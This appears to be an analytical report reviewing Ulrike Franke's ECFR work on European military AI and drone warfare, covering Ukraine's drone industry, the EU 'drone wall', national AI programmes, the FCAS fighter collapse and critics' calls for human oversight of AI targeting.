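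Later developments support Franke's point about the speed of change. In *Russia’s jet drones pose a security threat far beyond Ukraine*, Baratz (2026) describes jet-powered drones attacking Ukrainian cities. Defences built for the slow drones described in Franke's 2023 explainer may struggle against them. Eitvydas Bajarūnas, a member of an EU advisory body, similarly argues in *Europe is finally getting serious about drones, just in time* that the winners in drone warfare are those who innovate, produce and adapt faster.

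### Chinese parts

Production capacity is of limited use if the parts come from a country that may stop selling them. The Chinese company DJI made two-thirds of the world's consumer drones by 2016, after low Chinese prices pushed out Western competitors. China also makes most of the components, so Ukraine's drone industry depends on Chinese motors, video transmitters and even cheap plastic pieces.

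ECFR's article reports that Chinese export restrictions were already affecting Ukraine, and that complaints about faulty components had led to rumours of sabotage. Ukraine had begun to make more parts at home, but Franke expected this to take a long time and to require European help. The article also called for Europe to bring manufacturing back. The problem remained in September 2025, when an ECFR podcast, *Lessons for Europe*, discussed how Ukraine and Europe could find the money to reduce their dependence on Chinese components.

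Acting on this lesson would make the advice on quantity more expensive to follow. Ukraine's drones are cheap partly because they use Chinese parts, and European parts would probably cost more, at least at first. Franke said in the 2023 brief that governments might have to subsidise young drone companies or restrict cheap Chinese imports.

### Is Ukraine a guide to the next war?

Franke's first lesson in the later article is that "it will not always be like Ukraine". Franke expects drones in every future conflict, but thinks that Ukraine might be "a peak moment for drone warfare". The war is fought on land, over distances that small drones can cover, and air defences have often kept crewed aircraft away. Ukraine was also short of artillery ammunition. Franke notes that soldiers use FPV drones, which a pilot steers by live video, against tanks when they have nothing else, but that a proper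 anti-tank weapon is usually better. A war at sea, or one against China, would look very different. It could therefore be "a dangerous miscalculation" to conclude that small, cheap drones have beaten large, sophisticated ones.

Others draw a stronger conclusion from Ukraine. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the patterns of the war "neither isolated nor anomalous" and sees similar effects from Myanmar to the Middle East. Bajarūnas expects the drone era to outlast this war. *In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) warns that Russia could use drones against the rest of Europe on a much larger scale once the fighting in Ukraine pauses, and argues that Europeans will need Ukraine's help to prepare. On this view, Europe should copy Ukraine's cheap mass production more fully and worry less about whether the next war will be like this one.

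The researcher Anton Shekhovtsov, in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, attributes 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides in Ukraine to drones. That figure is not enough to settle the argument, because a shortage of other weapons would also raise it. But it does show how much European forces would have to learn if they fought under similar conditions.

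The weight Franke's caution deserves depends on the war a country is preparing for. For Poland or the Baltic states, the most likely opponent is Russia, which would fight on land with the drones and tactics it has developed in Ukraine. These countries have good reason to copy a great deal from Ukraine. Franke's warning applies better to navies, and to governments tempted to give up aircraft and artillery to pay for quadcopters.

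### The "drone wall"

In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Hours later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a "drone wall", a network of sensors, jammers and interceptors along the EU's eastern border. The idea appealed partly because the response in Poland had been expensive. *Building Europe's Drone Wall* (Johnson, 2025) reports that F-35 pilots fired missiles costing more than €400,000 each, while a Russian Shahed drone costs about $20,000 and a decoy even less. Franke had warned about this cost mismatch in her 2023 explainer.

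Franke discussed the plan for a drone wall on 20 November 2025 at an online briefing of the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), announced in DGAP's *The Drone Wall* (2025). Franke objected to politicians using the plan as "a silver bullet to all of our security questions". Drones had appeared near airports in Copenhagen and Berlin, but these generally had not taken off from Russia or Belarus, so defences on the border would not have stopped them. Two days later Franke repeated on Bluesky that the wall could not solve all of Europe's security problems.

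Franke was more optimistic about the timetable than Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, who did not expect the wall to be ready within three or four years. The Commission was aiming for the end of 2027. According to Johnson, Franke called that date "ambitious, but not impossible", because radars, acoustic sensors and other parts of the system already existed. They expected national armed forces to operate it and stressed that the countries' systems had to work together.

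By July 2026 Franke's tone had changed. In a World Politics Review column summarised by the news site DroneXL (2026), they described the EU's drone defences as "largely missing in action" and said there were no plans for a continuous line along the border. Romania alone had recorded more than 40 incursions in the first half of the year. Countries were building their own defences and often testing the same equipment separately. Franke wanted the EU to fund and coordinate this work, and to press border states that were doing too little. Franke also warned against adding migration control and crime fighting to the project, much as they had objected to the airport argument in November.

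The 2027 deadline has not yet passed, but Pistorius's doubts now look better founded. According to a leaked report described in Euronews' *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns* (2026), only a third of the EU's counter-drone programmes will deliver by 2030. NATO has a separate project for its eastern flank and is aiming for a first counter-drone capability in 2027, Adamowski reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (2026).

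## How was the work received, and did Europe change course?

European governments take military AI much more seriously than they did in 2019. Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did more to change their minds than any research paper, and Franke's account of Germany supports this. In *The trouble with FCAS*, an ECFR article from late 2025, she writes that before 2022 Berlin saw joint defence projects mainly as a way to improve European cooperation, and that it has since paid more attention to military matters and learned more about them.

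### Citations and influence

Simona Soare, in *European Military AI*, cites Franke's 2019 paper alongside two other works for the point that people often underestimate or neglect Europe's role in the race to adopt AI, or cast Europe as a "third way". Soare's chapter asks why European approaches are lagging behind, and Franke also sees a lag. Soare's introduction stresses investment and Europe's dependence on others, while Franke was mostly concerned with missing strategies and a narrow public debate.

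The FCAS Forum, a website about the responsible use of technology in the fighter project, hosts a copy of the ECFR paper. According to a note at the end of the 2025 article, Franke volunteers in a group at Airbus that considers how FCAS can use new technology responsibly. Airbus was one of the two main parties to the dispute over the jet, so this connection is relevant to Franke's account of it.

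A citation or a hosted copy shows that specialists found the paper useful, but not that it influenced policy. That would take evidence such as an official saying the paper changed a plan. Later policies match Franke's advice in places, but a nearby war gave governments a much stronger reason to adopt them.

### What the three countries did next

Germany has probably changed most. Its 2018 strategy devoted a single sentence to military AI, leaving it to the defence ministry. The armed forces have since started Uranos KI, a project that uses AI to combine data from drones, radars and other sensors and is intended for the German brigade in Lithuania. In 2023 the government chose a system with Helsing software for the electronic warfare version of its Eurofighter jets. Both projects use AI to improve reconnaissance or existing aircraft, the kind of use that Franke thought the German debate ignored.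 She also describes the defence industry as "largely a pariah" in Berlin before the invasion, and says that manufacturers such as Rheinmetall have since moved closer to the government.

France started ahead in military AI and has continued to invest in it. In 2024 the defence ministry created a military AI agency, AMIAD, with a budget of about €300 million a year. That is three times what the ministry promised for AI research in 2018, although the two figures may not cover the same things. AI may also improve older French equipment. Shamiev and Verdi (2025), in *Smarter Spending Today, Safer Societies Tomorrow*, report that adding it to the Caesar howitzer could cut ammunition use by 30 percent.

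In June 2022 the UK published the military AI strategy it had lacked. The UK's best-known military AI project is ASGARD, a network that links sensors, software and weapons so that troops can find and strike targets faster. The British Army tested it in Estonia in May 2025. A month later the government's Strategic Defence Review called for a much larger "digital targeting web" by 2027, for which ministers promised £1 billion. Earlier, in December 2023, another House of Lords committee had asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government again declined.

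Franke's complaint about silence therefore no longer applies to any of the three countries, and Germany has moved much closer to France. It is harder to tell how well their forces can use AI in a war. Budgets and trials are only early steps, and exercises cannot reproduce Russian jamming on the scale that Ukrainian units face.

### Did the Commission follow Franke's advice?

The Commission has mostly dealt with military AI inside broader defence plans instead of writing the coordinating strategy that Franke proposed. Its 2025 white paper on defence grouped AI with quantum technology, cyber and electronic warfare as one of seven gaps in Europe's capabilities. In *The Fog of AI War* (2026), Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, lists several newer initiatives, including a roadmap for the defence industry and an action plan on drones. Csernatoni was still calling for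 enforceable European red lines in April 2026.

The EU does have one red line. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund (EDF) bars funding for the lethal autonomous weapons that negotiators had agreed in 2019 to exclude. It does not stop a member state from developing such a weapon with its own money.

The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption is unsurprising, because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of member states. As a result, the civilian model Franke hoped to copy now has legal force but does not cover the armed forces.

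The European Parliament wanted to go further. In 2018 it called for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and in January 2021 it asked for an EU strategy to prohibit them. Neither resolution is binding, and Parliament has little say over defence policy.

Franke's most practical suggestion, shared training systems, has done better. In 2022 the European Defence Fund invited bids for shared image-recognition databases, which are close to what the 2019 paper proposed. The fund was set up to spend €7.3 billion by 2027 and later received another €1.5 billion for digital and other advanced technologies, according to Shamiev and Verdi. The share that goes to AI is hard to calculate because AI is often one part of a larger project on sensors, drones or communications, as one would expect if it is an enabler.

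Little of this research has reached soldiers so far. People from industry and outside experts told Shamiev and Verdi that turning EDF projects into usable equipment was slow and involved too much paperwork, and the fund's interim evaluation found the same. The leaked EU report on delayed counter-drone programmes describes a similar problem. Euronews reports that investment grew sixfold in 2025, but the leaked report attributes the delays to fragmented procurement and an industry that struggles to keep up with drone technology. Franke was right to worry about coordination, but the difficulty here seems to be how governments buy equipment rather than what they think of AI.

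### Why the FCAS fighter collapsed

FCAS ran into trouble, as the 2019 paper had warned, and its central part, the crewed fighter, is no longer going ahead. But the partners fell out over control of the aircraft, not over AI.

FCAS had three parts: the jet, a swarm of highly autonomous drones, and a "combat cloud" to connect everything. The French company Dassault led work on the jet, and Airbus led on the drones and the cloud, but the companies could not agree on what leading meant. Franke explains in ECFR's article that Dassault wanted to choose the subcontractors itself and share little intellectual property, while Germany wanted knowledge to be shared because it hoped to learn how to build such an aircraft. Franke heard privately from officials in both countries that many in Berlin felt France just wanted Germany to pay for a French plane, while the French felt Germany was after their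 know-how and their market.

France had a lot to lose because Dassault's existing fighter, the Rafale, made up two-thirds of the country's €27 billion in arms exports in 2022. Germany is also more reluctant than France to sell weapons beyond its closest partners, which could have limited exports of a joint jet.

France and Germany needed different planes. France wanted one that could carry nuclear weapons and fly from an aircraft carrier. Germany needed neither capability, and had already decided to buy American F-35s for its part in NATO's nuclear missions, as the German broadcaster DW reports. Franke adds that Germany preferred a heavier aircraft with a longer range.

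In early June 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up on the fighter jet in the €100 billion FCAS project, according to Rinke (2026) in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*. A German official quoted in AFP's *Merz, Macron agree to halt FCAS fighter jet plan* said the two leaders had concluded that the companies would be unable to build a combat aircraft together. The official added that the network linking aircraft and drones would continue as a European system. It may keep the FCAS name, which would spare Macron from declaring the whole project dead.

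Within days, Airbus and seven other companies, six of them German, announced a consortium called "Team Gen 6" to build a replacement, according to Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*. The companies needed new money soon because their FCAS contracts were due to end in 2026, Sprenger (2026) reports in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*. Airbus was still waiting, apparently in October, for the German and Spanish governments to choose a partnership for the next fighter, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*.

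#### Who or what was to blame?

Franke discussed the FCAS crisis on ECFR's podcast and, after the project collapsed, in a television interview. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *End of FCAS ‘flagship project’ marks setback for Franco-German cooperation*, Franke said the project had put together industrial rivals who "never really had the incentive to properly work together". Franke thought Dassault's reputation for being difficult mattered less than the design of the partnership.

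Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, puts more of the blame on politicians, arguing that the project was not doomed from the start, that several parts of it made real progress, and that it mainly lacked political direction. This only partly conflicts with Franke's view that political will was not enough. Merz and Macron plainly wanted a deal and spent months looking for one, but the governments never settled which aircraft to build or who would have the final say.

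The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) offers the explanation closest to Franke's 2019 argument. It says different strategic cultures made the industrial dispute worse, since France values independent military action and Germany plans to fight as part of NATO. Franke had also expected deep-rooted differences between the two countries to damage joint projects, and they did, but through the requirements for the jet.

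Franke's later article barely mentions AI, except as a typical part of a modern fighter system. The parts of FCAS that depend most on AI may outlast the jet. The cloud is set to continue, though in late 2025 Franke doubted that the drone swarm would survive without the fighter it was meant to accompany. If the drones go ahead as a joint project, they could still lead to the argument over AI that Franke predicted.

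### What Franke's colleagues added

Franke's colleagues at ECFR have examined in more detail what Europe should build. Dmytro Kuleba, Ukraine's foreign minister until September 2024, argues in ECFR's June 2025 policy brief *How to arm a pacifist* that the EU must act faster, simplify its rules and prepare for future wars instead of past ones. EU countries have fewer cold-war forces to maintain than Russia or the United States, so he thinks they could move straight to a "software-defined military" with AI and automation built in from the start.

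Kuleba's best example is the cost of destroying a tank. In 2022 Ukraine used Javelin missiles, which cost about €200,000 each. Two years later, five FPV drones at €1,000 each could destroy a tank for about a fortieth of the cost. This comparison probably overstates the saving, because it leaves out the many drones lost to jamming and the cost of training pilots. Kuleba does not think drones can replace soldiers, however, because only infantry can hold a trench.

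To speed things up, Kuleba proposes a "Schengen of military technology", in which participating countries accept one another's certificates and security checks. This would help small companies that now face different rules in each country. Kuleba suggests Article 44 of the Treaty on European Union as the legal basis, but this looks doubtful because the article lets a group of states carry out a mission and does not cover market rules. Kuleba also wants more money for research. EU members spent about 4 percent of their defence budgets on it in 2023, compared with around 15 percent in the United States, although the two sides define research differently.

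Shamiev and Verdi, both ECFR fellows, published their brief with the Foundation for European Progressive Studies. They used documents and 14 interviews to rate four kinds of technology for a possible war with Russia in the Baltic states or Poland. The percentages are the weights given to each criterion, and "autonomy" means independence from foreign suppliers.

| Capability | Deterrence (30%) | Autonomy (25%) | Resilience (20%) | Scalability (15%) | Coherence (10%) | Score |
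|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Decisive | Limited | Limited | Substantial | Moderate | 3.30 |
| Space | Decisive | Limited | Moderate | Limited | Substantial | 3.30 |
| Cyber | Marginal | Limited | Substantial | Moderate | Substantial | 2.45 |
| Electronic warfare | Moderate | Marginal | Limited | Limited | Limited | 2.05 |

The scores fit a scale from 1 for "marginal" to 5 for "decisive". The order stays the same if all five criteria count equally. The ratings are matters of judgement, so the decimals suggest more precision than the method can provide. Shamiev and Verdi conclude that drones offer the biggest gains in the short term and space in the long term.

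Shamiev and Verdi give AI no row of its own because they treat it as a "force multiplier" for the other technologies, much as Franke calls it an enabler. One of their interviewees knew of 20 to 25 Ukrainian firms adding narrow AI to drones, for instance to help the drones cope with jamming, but was highly sceptical about swarms. In 2019 Franke had seen swarms as one of the clearest cases of AI creating a new military capability.

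Their main practical idea is a "handover rule". Any project with defence potential funded by the EU's civilian research programmes would have to file a plan for military prototypes, trials and certification. This would address the delay between research and use, but it would also add to researchers' paperwork.

#### Which dependencies are tolerable?

ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite*, a 2026 article by two visiting fellows, addresses the problem Starlink had revealed in Ukraine. It argues that Europe can rely on allies for things it could replace, but not for things somebody else could switch off. Under this rule, Europe could import American jets and air defences, provided Washington cannot disable their software, but should control its own satellite navigation, secure communications, military cloud and computing power for AI. It could buy ordinary drone parts abroad if several trusted suppliers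 made them, but would need to control the drones' software and data links.

Control also requires physical protection. Iranian drones hit large data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and the two fellows want Europe to spread out its most important data centres and include them in air defence plans.

The rule is more useful than a general call for European technological sovereignty, because governments can use it to decide where to save money. The United States supplied 58 percent of the arms that European NATO members imported between 2021 and 2025, and Europe could not replace all of that quickly. But the rule is stricter than it first appears, because a modern fighter needs regular software updates and spare parts, and a supplier can eventually ground it by withholding these, even without a hidden switch. The article also recommends contracts that guarantee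 supplies, but these only help if the supplier honours them in a crisis.

### Csernatoni's criticism

In Carnegie Europe's *Europe Needs a Strategy for its Turn to New Defense Tech* (2026), Csernatoni argues that the EU is moving fast to fund drones, missile defences and satellites without a clear account of the wars it expects, the results it wants or the political limits it will keep. Csernatoni considers the projects necessary but writes that "a shield is a posture, not a strategy". The EU also regulates civilian AI to protect people's rights while it speeds up military innovation on a separate rationale.

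Some European governments would object that the Commission should not write such a strategy, because decisions about weapons belong to member states and NATO. Others think the EU should carry out the strategies it already has. Csernatoni acknowledges both objections. The first is serious, since the Commission commands no troops and cannot decide which war Europe's armies should train for. It could still attach conditions to its own funding, as the EDF already does. Shamiev and Verdi avoid much of this criticism because they name the opponent and the likely battlefield before they recommend anything.

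The second part of the criticism, about human oversight, is harder to answer. Csernatoni accepts that AI saves lives, for instance by coordinating defences against ballistic missiles, but argues that it often leaves people too little time to make a real decision. The main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored tens of thousands of Palestinian men as possible targets. Analysts formally approved each recommendation, but reportedly spent an average of 20 seconds on it, largely to confirm that the target was male.

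The Ukrainian targeting system that Franke described in 2023 gives a person little more time, though recognising a tank at the front is usually easier than judging whether a man in a city is a combatant. Even so, Franke's brief treated that speed mainly as an advantage, and ASGARD is also meant to be fast. Csernatoni wants European forces to accept that some targeting must stay slow, and to treat the time a person needs to question the software as an asset. She also proposes red lines at every stage, from development and procurement to exports and military doctrine.

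The ECFR work offers less on this point. Kuleba recommends AI-enhanced targeting without explaining how people would control it. The article on software and satellites is about whether a foreign government could switch off a European weapon, and leaves open who in Europe should approve its use.
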